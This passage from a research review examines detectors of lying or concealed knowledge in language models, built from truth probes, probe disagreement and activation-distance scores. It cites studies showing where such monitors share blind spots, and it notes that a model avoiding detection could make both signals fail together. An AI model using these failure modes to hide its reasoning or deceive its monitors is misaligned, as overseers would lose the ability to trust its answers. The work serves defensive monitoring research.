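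Jayabahu didn't compute an anomaly score. Distance from the ally trials would probably be high on rival trials, because the model has to represent whom it is answering. A high distance would catch the lies of a model that always lies to rivals, but it would flag honest answers to rivals just as readily. And if the candidate probes agreed, an AND rule wouldn't flag the answer, whatever the distance.

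In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) found a similar confusion between an answer being correct and the model judging it correct. Lu sampled answers to questions about mathematics and film actors from four models with up to 14 billion parameters, then asked each model whether its answer was right. The model's judgement is usually right, so a probe fitted to correctness labels could track either correctness or the model's judgement.

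Lu then tested the probes on wrong answers that the model endorsed and correct answers that it rejected. In all eight tests, a probe fitted on one subject and applied to the other tended to rank the wrong answers above the correct ones, with AUROCs for this reversed order ranging from 0.567 to 0.874. Lu selected these cases deliberately, so the results don't show how common they are. An anomaly score seems unlikely to help with them, because a wrong answer that the model endorses may come from its usual way of answering.

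### How often probes share an error

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) come closest to testing both signals on shared errors in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They fitted truth probes on 15 open models and compared pairs of probes from different models on five data sets. On average, both difference-of-means probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of the false statements, compared with the 5.4% expected if their errors were independent. Correlation between the probes' errors, which averaged 0.28, accounted for the remaining 3.7 points.

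When the more accurate probe in a pair accepted a false statement, the other rejected it only about 43% of the time, so disagreement missed more than half of these errors. Fitting the two probes on separate halves of the training data did not change the rate of shared errors. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The candidates in a hybrid detector all read the same model, so their errors are probably more correlated than the errors in these pairs.

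Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether a Mahalanobis distance could identify false statements that both probes had accepted. The average AUROC was 0.626 for difference-of-means probes and 0.571 for logistic ones. For the difference-of-means probes, the AUROC was 0.889 on a collection of short factual sentences but 0.496, no better than guessing, on yes-or-no questions about long passages. Unrelated variation between the passages may have obscured the signal.

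The probes' own confidence was more useful. Ranking the accepted statements by how close the less confident probe was to 50% gave AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.773. For the errors that difference-of-means probes shared, the two models' logistic probes, which are better truth probes, did better still, with an AUROC of 0.90.

This is discouraging for hybrids, but it isn't a full test of one. The researchers measured distance from the centre of all statements that both probes accepted, including false ones. Distance from a carefully checked trusted set might work better. The models were also judging ordinary statements, so there was no concealment to detect.

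A builder can find some shared errors without labels by giving the probes a statement and its opposite. If two probes both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, they must share an error. On three of the data sets, contradictions like this revealed 5% to 39% of the probes' shared errors. In another 23% to 73%, both probes accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. These verdicts are consistent, so without labels they look the same as correct ones.

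### Unanimous wrong answers in medicine

Repeated answers from one model can also be unanimous and wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had Qwen3-8B answer each medical exam question eight times. All eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 questions from the MedQA benchmark, and the unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). If each answer had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, all eight would be wrong on fewer than one question in 10,000. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

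These were sampled answers and not probe verdicts, so the percentages don't carry over to truth probes.

Disagreement was informative in this study. When the eight answers conflicted, the system retrieved medical documents and asked the model again, for up to eight rounds. Of the answers it settled on in the fourth round, 58.2% were wrong.

The vote could not reveal errors among the unanimous answers, so the researchers had the system search for documents that supported a different answer, then asked the model the question again. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% where it had been right. On MedQA, combining this test with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another gave an AUROC of 0.685. Adding the probability that the model had assigned to its responses raised it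 to 0.730.

A different kind of signal can find some errors on which every vote agrees. Wang and colleagues didn't test a distance over activations, so it's unclear whether an anomaly score would also find them.

### When every predictor ignores the evidence

The clearest example of a blind spot that disagreement and distance may share comes from robotics. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) simulated a robot pushing a T-shaped block across a surface. They trained three neural networks to predict what the camera would show next and measured disagreement as the spread of the predictions. All three networks received image features from the same encoder, whose weights were frozen while the predictors trained.

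Partway through each run, the researchers changed the simulated world. The table compares the results with identical runs in which nothing changed.

| Change | Physical prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times as large | 0.77 times as large |
| More friction between robot and block | 1.45 times as large | 1.07 times as large |
| Different lighting | unchanged | 1.13 times as large |

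On the slippery floor, the block kept sliding after each push. The networks disagreed less than before, even though their errors almost tripled. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary runs, disagreement flagged only 2% of the slippery ones. The lighting change had no physical effect, but it raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

Khan and Šiljak explain that networks do not disagree over evidence they all ignore. Each network received three consecutive frames, enough to infer how the block was moving. To test whether the networks used this information, the researchers replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%. Substituting earlier frames from an unrelated run raised the error by 6% to 65%. The networks therefore used what the frames showed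 but ignored how the block had moved between them.

Training did little to make the ensemble's members use the block's motion, because friction never varied and the current frame and the robot's next action were nearly enough to predict the next frame. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble wouldn't solve the problem, because none of its members would use the relevant evidence.

They also point out that standard distance scores depend on how an input looks, and changing the friction doesn't change the image. Combining such a score with disagreement would therefore miss the slippery floor, whether by an AND rule, an OR rule or score fusion. With ASTRANet, by contrast, the anomaly detector flagged the blazar that all six networks had misclassified.

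The blind spot may be only partial, since Khan and Šiljak didn't test a distance score. They did train a classifier on the frozen features of three-frame sequences, and it distinguished the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.77. The features contained some evidence of the change, so a distance score computed over several frames might detect part of it. It would probably do worse than the classifier, though, because it isn't trained on labelled examples of slippery floors.

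Comparing each prediction with the frame that followed worked better than disagreement. The prediction error was 2.08 times as large on the slippery floor, but it can be measured only after the next frame is observed.

The study covers one simulated task, and the researchers trained their three networks for much less time than the published model the networks are based on. The published model also ignored the block's motion, so short training doesn't explain that finding.

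A hybrid detector would have the same problem if all its probes tracked what people would believe and its anomaly score left out the activations that revealed the tampering. For example, a distance computed only at the last token could miss an anomaly that appears only in how activations change from one token to the next. A model under pressure to avoid detection could also make both signals fail together.

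### Disagreement about harmless answers

An AND rule might not remove false alarms like the one from the lighting change. The change raised disagreement, and a classifier identified the new lighting perfectly from the features, so a distance over those features could easily rise as well.

In language models, much of the disagreement between a truth probe and the model's answer has also been harmless. In 2023, Liu and colleagues sorted such disagreements into three kinds, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small and old by current standards.

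| Kind | Model's answer | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Confident and wrong | Uncertain |
| Deception | Confident and wrong | Confident and right |
| Heterogeneity | More accurate on some inputs | More accurate on others |

The researchers use "deception" as a label for the pattern in the table and do not claim that the models intended to deceive. A detector of concealed knowledge should flag this pattern. The pattern was common on only one of the three question sets, a collection of true and false factual claims called CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On the other two sets, the probe and the model rarely contradicted each other with high confidence.

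The size of the disagreement doesn't show whether it is harmless. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 95% and the probe gives it 55%, a gap of 2.7 in log-odds. This is confabulation if "yes" is wrong, but if "yes" is right, the model has done better than the probe on this question and flagging its answer would be a false alarm. The favourable calculation for rival features doesn't apply here, because the model and the probe are estimating the same thing, not representing two different concepts.

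Besides the difference in calibration described earlier, Liu and colleagues' comparison favoured the probes. On CREAK, the probe on GPT-J was right 71.0% of the time and the model 50.4%, but the probe had learned from labelled examples while the model answered without any. After the researchers finetuned GPT2-XL on question–answer pairs, it answered more accurately than a probe on the original model on two of the three datasets, by 4.0 points on CREAK and 6.9 points on science questions.

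More recent work finds that a single misplaced threshold can account for most of the gap. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half didn't, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, so it contradicted the model on hundreds of questions.

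The model's output probabilities contained most of the same information. Its log-odds for "yes" over "no" had an AUROC of 0.887, but every value was above zero, the average by 4.6 standard deviations. Moving the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the log-odds' AUROC. Probes kept a small but real advantage in larger models. On 82 questions that the 4-billion-parameter version got wrong, a probe gave the right verdict 63.4% of the time.

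A hybrid that counts the model's answer as one more verdict should therefore use the model's log-odds, rescaled on the trusted set, instead of its "yes" or "no". A constant bias towards "yes" would then cancel out. But Villuri and colleagues found that the bias depends on how the question is phrased. When they applied a threshold from one phrasing to another whose bias differed by two standard deviations, accuracy was only 63% to 75%. So an unfamiliar phrasing could produce disagreement about honest answers. If it also made the activations look unusual, the anomaly score would rise too, and the AND rule would keep the false alarm.

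Some changes of wording should be easier to handle. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested truth probes on medical questions and found that changing the register, or style of language, left the truth direction largely intact. If the candidate probes all stay accurate under such a change, they should still agree even when the new style raises the distance, and the AND rule would work as intended. Negation broke the probes, and so did switching to a different collection of questions, even when both collections came from medical exams.
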